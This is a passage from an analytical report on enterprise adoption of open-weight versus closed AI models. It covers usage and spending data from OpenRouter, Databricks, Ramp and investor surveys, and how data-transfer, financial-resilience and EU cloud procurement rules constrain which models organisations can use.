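where *open* marks whether the weights are public. The coefficient *d* is the difference in log use between an open and a closed model with the same price and scores. It came out between about −1.0 and −2.1, depending on which scores the equation included. Since *e*^−1.0 is 0.37 and *e*^−2.1 is 0.12, an open model got 63 to 88 per cent less use than a comparable closed one.

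The size of that effect is uncertain. The equation covered between 82 and 264 models, and *d* stayed large but was no longer statistically significant in the versions that let test scores matter differently for open and closed models. The equation also counts every model once, which could produce part of the result. If five similar open models share the demand that would otherwise go to one, each looks underused.

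Some popular closed models were worse than an open rival on both price and score. GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 on GPQA and cost $2.00 per million tokens, while Qwen3-235B, the model Saint-Luc runs, scored 0.75 and cost $0.18. GPT-4.1 still got far more use. For each week from June to August 2025, Nagle and Yue looked for cases like this and calculated how much moving to the open model would have cut the total bill. The weekly reductions ranged from 57 to 80 per cent, with a median of 70.6 per cent. Applied to an estimated $35.1 billion market for model access, the median gives a saving of $24.8 billion a year.

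The percentage is more reliable than the dollar figure. Nagle and Yue describe their market sizes as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the saving ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion across the sizes they tried. For their preferred estimate, they take a figure of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures and project it forward along a growth curve. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI that year. Applications accounted for $19 billion of this, which leaves about $18 billion for models and all other infrastructure. With an $18 billion market, the saving would be $12.7 billion, although model vendors also receive some of what companies pay for applications. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited market figures for 2025 and finds that the largest is about 40 times the smallest.

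The simulation also assumes that switching costs nothing and that the new model uses as many tokens as the old one. Nagle and Yue found that some users could have saved by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model, so part of the saving doesn't require open weights.

Buyers may also have been paying for something the tests did not measure. The coding test in the study consists of competition problems, which are a poor measure of how well a model can change a large existing program. According to Dataconomy, programming grew from 11 per cent to more than half of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025. In one September week, Anthropic, whose models many programmers preferred, received about 62 per cent of the revenue that went to the ten largest developers. A closed model can score lower on general tests and still do much better on difficult software work, as Claude Fable 5.1 did against Kimi on Surge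 AI's test.

Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations for the low use of open models but can't tell from their data which ones apply. Self-hosting would remove few of these obstacles and make some worse.

| Possible explanation | What buyers may be reacting to | If the buyer ran the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks miss something | Safety, style or invented facts in everyday use | No change, since the model is the same |
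| Switching costs | Prompts and software tuned to one model | Higher, because the buyer also has to set up servers |
| Legal recourse | Accountability that a small host may not offer | None, since there is no outside host |
| Several suppliers | Systems that divide work among model families | No change |
| Security | Leaks through a foreign-trained model or an untrusted host | The host is gone, but doubts about the model remain |
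| Stage of the work | A habit of using open models for experiments or late fine-tuning of a system, and closed ones at launch | No change |
| Inattention | Ignorance of better and cheaper models | No change |
| Caution | The belief that nobody loses a job for choosing a famous vendor | Stronger, because the buyer's own staff answer for failures |
| Mistaken beliefs about open models | Fear that using one exposes private data | Easier to correct |
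| Mistaken beliefs about foreign models | Confusion between a model's origin and the place where it runs | Easier to correct |

In an interview for Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle counts switching costs among the valid concerns, because people build a whole set of tools around one closed model. He calls the fear that open models make private data public a misconception. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, so he has a professional interest in wider use of open models.

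### A market with little custody for sale

Customers on OpenRouter send their text through it to another company whether they pick an open or a closed model. Third-party hosts run the open models, and the developers or their cloud partners run the closed ones. Neither option gives customers custody of the weights, so the study can't measure what a buyer would pay for it.

Self-hosting can lower the expected loss from leaks and interruptions, which is part of *r* in the earlier inequality. Renting an open model from a small host may raise that loss if the buyer trusts the host less than it trusts OpenAI or Google. Nagle and Yue found that most buyers turned down a large discount when it came with little extra control. That finding is compatible with buyers valuing custody highly or not at all.

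They argue that their sample makes the finding conservative, because people who choose a marketplace are more open to switching than the average buyer. They concede that the sample misses organisations that run open models themselves, but note that it also misses security-conscious ones that contract directly with closed vendors. This is a fair defence of the overall 80 per cent, but it doesn't resolve the question for hospitals and banks, which may have left the marketplace for either alternative to gain more control. The study also leaves out models that customers have trained further, although being able to do this is one of the main reasons for wanting the weights.

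### The shift in 2026

Open models have since overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter. Tunguz (2025) reports that the open models' share held at 22 to 25 per cent through most of 2025, apart from a brief rise to 35 per cent. According to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Chinese open models alone had more than half of all usage by the middle of 2026. 吕 (2026), in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国*, a brief in a Chinese financial newspaper, counts 27 consecutive weeks to 1 November in which Chinese models handled more of OpenRouter's tokens than American ones.

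Spending has shifted towards open models less than token use has. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as customers turned to cheaper models. If closed models still cost six times as much per token as open ones, an open share of half the tokens would be only a seventh of the spending. Dataconomy describes how developer tools gave free access to MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, which increased its token count. Free use is weak evidence of what customers would choose if they had to pay.

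Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, has published its own index since November 2026. It draws on more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), and most of them are probably more typical companies than OpenRouter's developers. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 7.3 per cent of tokens in July to 30.9 per cent in November. These figures count only requests to models that Databricks hosts. They exclude requests that customers send through the same gateway to models hosted elsewhere, such as on OpenAI's own servers, so the open share of these companies' total AI use could be quite different.

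Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of about 400 people who make AI decisions at American companies. Its report, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, puts open models at 19 per cent of usage in September 2026, up from 11 per cent a year earlier, and at 4 per cent of spending. The spending share had been 6 per cent, according to 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the survey. The newspaper gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19 per cent of tokens would account for 4.2 per cent of spending, which is consistent with the report's figure.

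That share fell because companies' spending on closed models rose faster than their spending on open ones, which also grew. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), another Chinese report on the survey, use of open models grew 22.5-fold in a year while their average price fell to less than a third of what it had been. Spending on them must therefore have risen almost sevenfold.

Ramp, which supplies companies with payment cards and expense software, finds a much smaller open-weight market when it counts customers. It tracks payments to *model-serving platforms*, the hosts and marketplaces through which companies use open models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 5.8 per cent of businesses that buy AI paid such a platform in June 2026, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the share at 6.4 per cent by August,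 or 3.6 per cent of all businesses. Ramp thinks actual open-weight use is probably lower, because the platforms also sell closed models.

Of the firms that used these platforms in June, 96.4 per cent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Only about two in every thousand AI-buying firms paid a platform but neither lab. American businesses have mostly been adding open models to the closed ones they use instead of replacing the closed ones.

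Large companies were leaning towards closed models at the start of the year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveyed 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed firms. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that over a third preferred closed models, a share that had grown steadily since March 2024. The executives cited the pace at which closed models improve, a shortage of AI specialists on their own staff, and data security. Up to two thirds of the sample either preferred open models or had no preference. The survey predates most of the 2026 growth on OpenRouter and Databricks.

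### Chinese models that nobody bills for

A congressional investigation has produced some of the best evidence on use that does not appear in payment records. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's first finding is that such use is already widespread but hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, briefed the chairmen's staff. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and inventory among the uses.

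Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operations for each. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

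Even if OpenRouter handled a workload like Airbnb's, it would add very little to the platform's token count. If each of the 250,000 summaries took 4,000 tokens, the total would be a billion tokens a day, or 7 billion a week. Agents on OpenRouter use 130.9 trillion tokens a week, according to Menlo Ventures, nearly 19,000 times as many. At Menlo's average prices, Airbnb's summaries would cost $130 a day with open models and $700 with closed ones. The difference, about $210,000 a year, is small for a company of Airbnb's size, so the chance to adapt the model may have mattered more to it than the price. Token counts mostly reflect the use of coding agents and include very little of the work that involves a company's most private records.

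The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) covers three companies, which are too few to generalise from, and the chairmen picked them to support a warning. The chairmen compare the models with the Chinese network equipment from Huawei and ZTE that American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and that cost billions to remove. The report announced its findings under a headline about China getting companies "addicted". The facts the companies supplied about their own systems are more useful than the report's claims about the wider economy.

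Applications also hide open-weight use. 观察者网 notes that Cursor builds on a Chinese open model. A company that subscribes to Cursor appears in spending data as the buyer of a coding tool, and its managers may not know which model they are using. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) drew on a survey of 102 people at or advising organisations with at least 100 employees. It found that 27 per cent of those who answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Most of the organisations that ran open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese laboratory. Stated preferences between open and closed models are not very meaningful when respondents don't know which kind they are running.

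### Why the figures disagree

The published shares run from 4 per cent to more than half, mainly because they have different denominators.

| Source | Measure | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | Tokens on OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% |
| Nagle and Yue | Spending on OpenRouter, same months | 4% |
| Asplund | Tokens on OpenRouter, mid-2026 | Over 50%, Chinese models alone |
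| Blake | Tokens to models that Databricks hosts, November 2026 | 31% |
| Menlo Ventures | Usage by American companies, September 2026 | 19% |
| Menlo Ventures | Spending on models, September 2026 | 4% |
| Ramp | AI-buying firms that pay a model-serving platform, August 2026 | 6% |

One pattern of behaviour can produce figures this far apart. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms that buy AI, 94 each send one unit of text to closed models. The other six each send 23 units, half to closed models and half to open ones at a sixth of the price. Six per cent of the firms then use open models, which receive 30 per cent of the tokens and 7 per cent of the money. The example only slightly simplifies Ramp's data, in which the median firm on a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June and the median AI-buying firm spent $10.59.

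Surveys often instead count whether a company has a model in *production*, meaning in regular use and not just on trial. Wang and colleagues found OpenAI's models in production at 78 per cent of the companies they surveyed. A company counts the same whether it runs one small chatbot or thousands of coding agents. It also counts once for each vendor it uses, so the vendors' shares add up to well over 100 per cent.

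Several of these sources have invested in the companies they measure. Andreessen Horowitz discloses its investment in OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. Both also back OpenRouter, as Nagle and Yue note. Databricks sells access to both open and closed models. Menlo's main conclusion, that spending follows capability, suits an investor in Anthropic, but Ramp's data independently supports it. Ramp's figures come from payments rather than executives' answers, and they also show the two big American labs keeping nearly all of their customers. The investors' claims about motives are harder to check, because payment records don't include customers' reasons.

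A research vendor recruited the executives in the a16z sample from its own database, and Wang and colleagues warn that the sample may over-represent companies that are ahead in adopting AI.

### What buyers want from open models

Advocates of open models often put control first. The Open Source Initiative attributes the success of open models partly to a desire for more control over how AI is designed and used. Fortune (2026) lists lower prices, more scope for *fine-tuning* (further training on an organisation's own examples), more control, and more assurance that a vendor won't use the customer's data to train a competing product. The House Homeland Security Committee names cost, customisation and near-frontier performance as the drivers of adoption, but not custody. These motives should lead to different behaviour, so they can be tested.

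Cost is the best-supported explanation. Use of open models grew fastest as their prices fell, and in the VentureBeat survey the share of respondents who named token prices as a factor in choosing infrastructure rose from 11 per cent in August 2026 to 23 per cent in September. But buyers who want to save money don't necessarily turn to open weights. Businesses told Ramp they had set company-wide defaults to steer staff from the most expensive closed models to cheaper ones from the same vendors. In its first month, Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model on sale, made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Organisations evidently accept weaker models regularly, often without gaining any more control.

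Spending can rise even when firms use cheaper AI. Among firms on model-serving platforms, median spending per employee rose by 21 per cent between May and June. Ramp suggests that cheap models let these firms do more.

Speed may matter too, but there is little evidence. Third-party hosts compete to return answers quickly. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, the Ramp economist Kharazian (2026) expects customer service departments to want fast, inexpensive models. None of these surveys separates speed from price.

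Few AI developers fine-tune models, which suggests that fine-tuning is not the main attraction of open models. 观察者网 reports from the Menlo survey that only 10 per cent of AI developers trained a model further in 2026, up from 6 per cent in 2025, and that 91 per cent of those relied on an outside partner. Wang and colleagues found that large companies had moved away from fine-tuning, preferring to write better instructions and send different tasks to different models. Airbnb is an exception, and an important one for organisations with a narrow task and plenty of examples.

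Privacy is the standard argument for self-hosting, yet the a16z executives gave data security as a reason to prefer closed models. About 80 per cent of them were comfortable using models hosted directly by the labs, compared with about 40 per cent in March 2024. Wang and colleagues call the result surprising. One explanation is that a company with few AI specialists may reasonably trust a large vendor's security team more than its own, especially given the Bonn radiologists' warning about leaks from local servers. Another is that companies mainly worried about vendors training on their customers' text, which a contract can rule out without changing where the model runs.

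Companies reduce their reliance on any one vendor by using several. In the a16z survey, 81 per cent of companies used or were testing at least three model families, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier. Having several suppliers gives a company bargaining power and a fallback, but it still depends on all of them. A model can be hard to replace when the company holds its weights, too. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system, even though no vendor could take the model away.

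Few buyers plan to run their own machines, which would be the most direct evidence of demand for custody. Of 62 organisations in the VentureBeat survey that were shopping for a new computing platform and named one, 8 per cent (about five) were considering their own cluster of processors and 5 per cent (about three) a self-managed open-source system. Google Cloud and Oracle's cloud each had 31 per cent. Buyers also have a financial reason to hesitate. Self-hosting pays off only when the hardware is busy, and 81 per cent of respondents with AI in production said the processors they used sat idle at least half the time.

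Most of the buyers in these sources, then, put price and performance ahead of custody. The claim that control drives adoption is better supported if control means being able to adapt a model or change hosts, which buyers can also do when a third party hosts the model. The sources can't establish that few organisations value custody highly, because payment records and gateways are least likely to capture the organisations that value it most.

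### Differences by size and sector

Among the firms in Ramp's data, open-weight use is concentrated in those that already buy a lot of AI. Ramp reports that first-time buyers still go to the American labs, while advanced customers increasingly add open models. Kharazian calculates that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and describes these businesses as largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. If a few hundred such firms changed which models they use, token shares could shift substantially even if the typical company changed nothing.

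Wang and colleagues found that startups often deploy fine-tuned open models and that large companies seldom do, although large companies can more easily afford the hardware. A startup that sells an AI product pays for every token its customers use, so a cheaper model raises its profit, and it usually has engineers who can maintain one. For a large company, the cost of a model may matter less than the trouble of approving a new supplier. In the a16z survey, 65 per cent of respondents preferred products from established suppliers where they existed, citing trust, easy integration and simple procurement.

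The choice of model also depends on the type of work. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Customer support's share rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Support work is repetitive, and a modest model can do much of it, so Kharazian sees it as a likely market for cheaper models. Airbnb's use of Qwen for customer support fits that view. Engineering relies more on the strongest models. Across all departments, four top-tier closed families (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

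There are almost no sector figures for open-weight use. About 15 of the 100 respondents in the a16z sample were in financial services and 10 in healthcare, too few to support a comparison. Ramp reports that information, finance and professional services lead in adopting AI of any kind, but that doesn't show which kind they choose. Hospitals, courts and ministries hardly appear in the data. Saint-Luc paid no model vendor for Qwen and sent nothing through a gateway, so none of these counts include the doctors who use its assistant.

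## Which laws and procurement rules limit the choice

Hospitals, courts and ministries barely appear in the usage figures, but they are among the organisations whose choices the law restricts most. These laws mostly regulate personal data, outsourcing and cloud computing, and few mention language models. They affect the choice of model by limiting where data may go and who may handle it.

Some rules forbid a hosted model, while others only make it dearer. A rule that adds cost raises *c*ₕ in the earlier inequality, and the organisation still compares the two models. A rule that forbids the hosted model leaves only the contained model or no model at all. The contained one is then worth using whenever

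*vq*ₛ − *c*ₛ − *r*ₛ > 0

In the earlier coding example, the weaker model gains the company an average of $160 per task before accounting for risk, and the stronger one gains $470. If the law forbids the stronger model, the company is still better off using the weaker one than none, but the ban costs it $310 per task. Such an organisation may use a contained model without valuing control at all, so its choice is weak evidence of its preferences.

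Compliance costs are often fixed, so they add more to the cost of each task for small users. Suppose a legal and security review of a hosted model costs $50,000. That adds $0.62 per task over 80,000 tasks, about the number Duke's staff gave Scout in eleven months, but $25 per task over 2,000. In the earlier summary example, an extra $0.62 per task would be just enough to make the contained model the better choice even if it reduced no risk. Contained models need reviews too, as Bonn's did, so the comparison should include only the difference in cost between the two reviews.

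Health privacy rules often permit hosted models on conditions that add cost. American law lets Duke send patients' records to a vendor that signs a contract agreeing to protect them. Since July 2024, German law has let hospitals process patient data in the cloud if the provider holds a particular security attestation and processes the data in the EU or certain other approved countries. That law alone did not require Bonn to run its own server.

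### American law and data stored in Europe

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it kept in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the matter in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. The Act requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its possession, custody or control when it receives a valid order, wherever it stores the data. It applies to companies that offer the public storage or processing over a network, a description that fits providers of hosted models well.

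Data residency therefore gives no protection against such an order. On 10 June 2025 a French Senate committee investigating public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French public bodies' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, and added that it had never happened. By then Microsoft had finished a programme to store and process its European customers' data in Europe.

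Carniaux's answer is good evidence of what the law allows, but weak evidence of how often authorities use it. Investigators need a warrant or similar legal process, which the provider can contest in court. The expected loss from a CLOUD Act order may be very small for a hospital, but a ministry negotiating with Washington could reasonably estimate it to be much higher.

Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key. This works less well with a hosted model, which needs readable text. Some processors can shield data from the operator during computation, but the customer then has to trust the chip and the vendor's configuration.

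A developer that only publishes weights never receives the customer's text, so it would have nothing to hand over if ordered to disclose that text. Microsoft likewise never receives Saint-Luc's patient files, but it can access the procedures and guidelines that the hospital keeps in Azure.

The EU has given its own authorities a similar power. Since August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed them to order companies that offer services in the EU to produce electronic evidence, wherever the companies store it.

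### Transfers of personal data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets organisations send such data outside the European Economic Area only under certain conditions. The simplest is an *adequacy decision*, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without one, an organisation can sign standard contractual clauses with the recipient, but it must also check that local law doesn't prevent the recipient from complying with them. The exceptions, such as explicit consent, are too narrow for routine use.

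The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two adequacy decisions for the United States. In the second ruling, Schrems II, in July 2020, the court found that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection, and it allowed no grace period. The current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and covers American companies that certify their compliance.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court judged the framework on the facts of July 2023, so its ruling doesn't settle whether later events have weakened the framework, such as the removal in January 2025 of members of the American board that oversees surveillance. The framework was still in force in June 2026, when the European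 Commission described its draft Cloud and AI Development Act as consistent with it (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). A European hospital could then lawfully send personal data to a certified American vendor, but a third defeat in court could immediately remove that legal basis and leave the hospital relying on contractual clauses.

The GDPR comes close to banning hosted Chinese models. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner found that DeepSeek's app was unlawfully transferring German users' data to China, and reported it to Apple and Google as illegal content. Bonn's hospital also uses a DeepSeek model, but the text never leaves the hospital's network, so no data goes to China. The GDPR can therefore rule out a developer's hosted service but still let organisations use its models if they can run them themselves.

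Storing data in Europe may not be enough to avoid transferring it abroad. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could remotely access European users' data. A vendor that offers a European region therefore also has to control who can log in from outside it.

### Exit plans for banks

Financial firms in the EU have had to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since 17 January 2025. DORA lets firms use hosted models but imposes duties on those that do, and these are heaviest when the service supports a "critical or important function". Before signing a contract for such a service, a bank must assess whether it could easily replace the provider and whether it already relies too much on that provider or on closely connected companies. It must also weigh alternatives, such as using several providers. It needs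 a documented and tested plan for leaving the provider without disrupting its business or harming its clients.

Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to decide which payments to hold for suspected fraud. If it has written all its instructions and tests for that model, just naming a second vendor is a poor exit plan. The bank would have to keep a second model tested and ready, and so pay part of its switching cost in advance. Planning is easier if the bank rents an open-weight model, because another host can run the same weights. A bank that uses a model only to draft marketing copy has much less to prepare.

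European supervisors also directly oversee the technology providers that the financial sector depends on most. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No company that mainly develops AI models was on the list. When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the supervision covers Amazon but not Anthropic.

### Payment data in India

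India's rule on payment data is stricter about keeping data in the country than DORA or the GDPR. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store their data on Indian payments only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but must bring the data back to India and delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. In July 2021 the Reserve Bank barred Mastercard from taking on new customers in India because it had not complied, and lifted the ban eleven months later.

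A payment company that sent this data to a hosted model abroad could not accept a vendor's usual practice of keeping logs for 30 days. It would need at least a service that keeps no data, one that stores the data in India, or a model of its own. Storing the data on an American company's server in Mumbai can meet the Reserve Bank's requirements, but US authorities can still demand it under the CLOUD Act.

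### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission published its draft Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. European providers' share of the region's cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. According to Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious but spare the US*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 70 per cent of that market. Many cloud companies sell "sovereign" versions of their services, but the Commission argues that these do not solve the main problems, because foreign laws still apply to the data and a foreign government could still disrupt the service.

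The Act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four "Union assurance levels", each of which includes the requirements of the levels below it. The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Level | Main requirements | Providers under foreign control | Assumed share of public-sector uses |
|---|---|---|---|
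| 1 | An EU-established provider, with its equipment and the customer's data in the EU unless the customer asks otherwise | Can qualify | 70% |
| 2 | Staff, subcontractors and technical support also in the EU, and an independent audit | Can qualify if they show that they can prevent foreign access and disruption | 20% |
| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens, and no foreign control of the provider | Can qualify only if the Commission has approved their home country | 9% |
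| 4 | A "high" cybersecurity certificate, and no foreign control over the software | Cannot qualify | 1% |

Providers assess themselves for level 1, and the large American ones already sell services that would probably qualify. One criterion is likely to exclude Chinese companies from every level. A foreign-controlled provider has to show that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reports since 2021.

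Level 2 is harder for an American company to meet. It must show auditors that neither the US government nor its parent company can access customers' data or interrupt the service, and that it won't have to enforce US sanctions that European law doesn't recognise. It must also list all the software it uses, block any remote feature that could disrupt the service, and plan how to replace foreign components.

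Each EU country, rather than each public body, would set the levels. It would have to carry out a risk assessment within a year of the Act taking effect, and again at least every two years. It would identify the public activities that help to preserve "public order", in areas such as defence, policing, justice, energy and health, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. It would have to consider how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign state obtained it or the service stopped. All other public activities would get level 1. If the Commission thought a country had chosen the wrong level, it could impose another. A body that had to change provider would get at most 12 months to do so.

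The Commission assumes that 30 per cent of uses will need more than level 1. In a public water company, for instance, payroll would probably need only level 1, while the system that warns of contamination might need level 2 or more. The assumption rests partly on France's existing scheme for trusted cloud services and on discussions with three public authorities, which together represented about 200 of an estimated 6,400 bodies in the most critical sectors. The Commission's percentages are best treated as rough guesses. They also count uses rather than contracts or money, so a single large defence contract could outweigh hundreds of payroll systems. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, was positive in its third opinion, *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), but still asked for improvements.

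Public bodies could avoid the required level if no recognised service can supply what they need and there is no adequate alternative, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. The first exemption could matter a lot for AI. Suppose a tax authority wants a hosted model that no level 3 provider offers, but a European provider at that level offers an open-weight model that is six months behind. The authority would have to argue that the weaker model is not an adequate alternative, and the draft forbids it from writing an artificially narrow specification to support that argument. The argument should fail for a task like summarising letters, where the two models perform about equally, but it would be stronger for difficult software work.

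None of this will be law until both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, approve the text. IAPP's *The EU's proposed CADA* warns that its substance and timetable could change considerably. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Members of the Parliament had endorsed its general aims a week earlier, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). The EU institutions hope to finish negotiating by the end of 2027. If they do, the first risk assessments would be due around the end of 2028, and some public bodies might not have to move until late 2029.

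### Too weak or too strict

Critics disagree about whether the Act would change too little or too much. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future expect the Act to preserve the status quo. About 70 per cent of public activities would stay at level 1, and American companies could still serve many of the rest through "sovereign cloud" arrangements at level 2. Public bodies whose work doesn't affect public order may also be unable to go above level 1, because the draft gives them no clear right to insist on more. Irion and Warso want them to have that right. They also want using several vendors to be the default, whereas the draft only asks governments to consider it.

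The Commission answers that its approach is proportionate because most public services don't need the strictest protection, which is probably true of a helpdesk system. But its own figures support much of the criticism. If American companies can qualify for levels 1 and 2, they can compete for 90 per cent of public uses. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports that the Commission also wants European providers to have 30 per cent of the whole market by 2035. Reserving a tenth of public-sector uses would contribute little to that goal, so the Commission would have to rely mainly on its other measures, such as joint purchasing and faster construction of data centres.

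The Act's effect will depend on how auditors interpret level 2. An American provider must show that it prevents foreign access, and Microsoft's testimony suggests that a promise to refuse it isn't enough. If auditors demand technical proof that the provider can't read the data, few hosted models will pass, and up to 30 per cent of public uses could be closed to American vendors. If they accept a European subsidiary with independent management, the figure will be nearer 10 per cent.

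CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, makes the opposite complaint. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), it argues that the draft excludes trusted companies because of where they have their headquarters, that no international provider could satisfy the framework, and that 27 national risk assessments would produce 27 different markets. It also objects to the conditions for approving a country at level 3, which include having no power to make a provider cut off service or enforce sanctions that European law doesn't recognise. CCIA says no major technology-producing nation meets the conditions, including the EU.

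The claim that nobody could qualify is wrong for level 1 and overstated for level 2. It is nearly correct for level 3, because the United States can order its companies to enforce its sanctions, and correct for level 4. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the approach as based on risk and purchasing rules rather than on excluding foreign providers. The Commission says the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement allows restrictions that protect public order. It also says common levels would replace a growing set of national schemes, so the market could become less fragmented. But governments could still assign the same activity to different levels, and the Commission would have to use its power to correct them.

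CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* makes the complaint more carefully, arguing for a test of who can control the data in practice instead of the provider's "passport". Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* also notes that a provider's level depends less on its engineering than on its ownership and home jurisdiction. A test of practical control makes sense for data that the customer encrypts. It is less convincing for hosted models that need readable text, because the CLOUD Act applies to companies under American jurisdiction however good their engineering is. In *Cloud AI Development Act*, the German digital industry association Bitkom welcomes the four levels but wants the EU to stay open to trusted partners.

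Private companies could come under similar rules. Firms in critical sectors such as banking and energy may voluntarily carry out the same kind of assessment, and the European Commission could make assessments and protective measures compulsory where circumstances justify it. CCIA fears that this would force companies to drop their preferred suppliers. The Commission expects regulated industries to copy public-sector requirements even where the law doesn't require it.

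### Whether cloud rules decide the model

The Act's assurance levels apply to cloud computing services, not models. The Act uses the definition in an existing cybersecurity law, under which a cloud computing service is a digital service that gives on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. A hosted model appears to qualify, because the customer is renting the computers that run it, but this isn't explicit in the draft. The definition excludes a server that a public body owns and runs for its own staff.

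Bonn could therefore keep DeepSeek on its own server without worrying about assurance levels. If it rented a hosted model instead, it might need level 2 or higher, since Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* gives health as an example of a sector that could affect public order. The Act would make self-hosting more attractive to public bodies without requiring it, though small bodies that can't afford a server would gain little.

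The position is less clear for a model on a rented European cloud, because the software rules might apply to it. EU law defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code uses. If auditors treat weights as software anyway, a European provider could hardly offer Claude or GPT at level 4, where no foreign company may control how a component develops. An open-weight model such as Qwen would be harder to judge, because Alibaba can't change a downloaded copy but does decide what goes into the next version. A European company that maintained its own adapted version would have a better claim to control it.

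Hardware doesn't count towards any level, so a service could reach level 4 while running entirely on American processors. Irion and Warso object to this because software and hardware dependencies are closely connected. They also found a gap in the training rules. From level 2 upwards, foreign companies may not train AI on data generated by using the service, but the ban doesn't explicitly cover all the data the customer enters, or training by the provider itself within the EU. A public body that wants these covered should write them into the contract.

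Another part of the draft does directly affect the choice of model. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to the European technology industry, including its use of models developed in the EU. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5 per cent, and says this must not decide the contract, though in a close contest it could. A bid built on a model from Mistral would earn credit that one built on Qwen would not, even if both ran on the buyer's own server. The credit favours European industry but gives the buyer no extra control over custody.

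The assurance levels also don't measure how good a model's answers are. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Public Authority under the EU Cloud and AI Act* (2026), Andrii Paziuk argues that the draft treats a public authority mainly as a purchaser of approved services. In his view, the authority must also be able to explain and correct decisions made with a service, intervene when something goes wrong, and leave the service. A benefits office could buy a level 4 service and still be unable to explain why its model had recommended refusing a claim.

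### Limits on Chinese open-weight models

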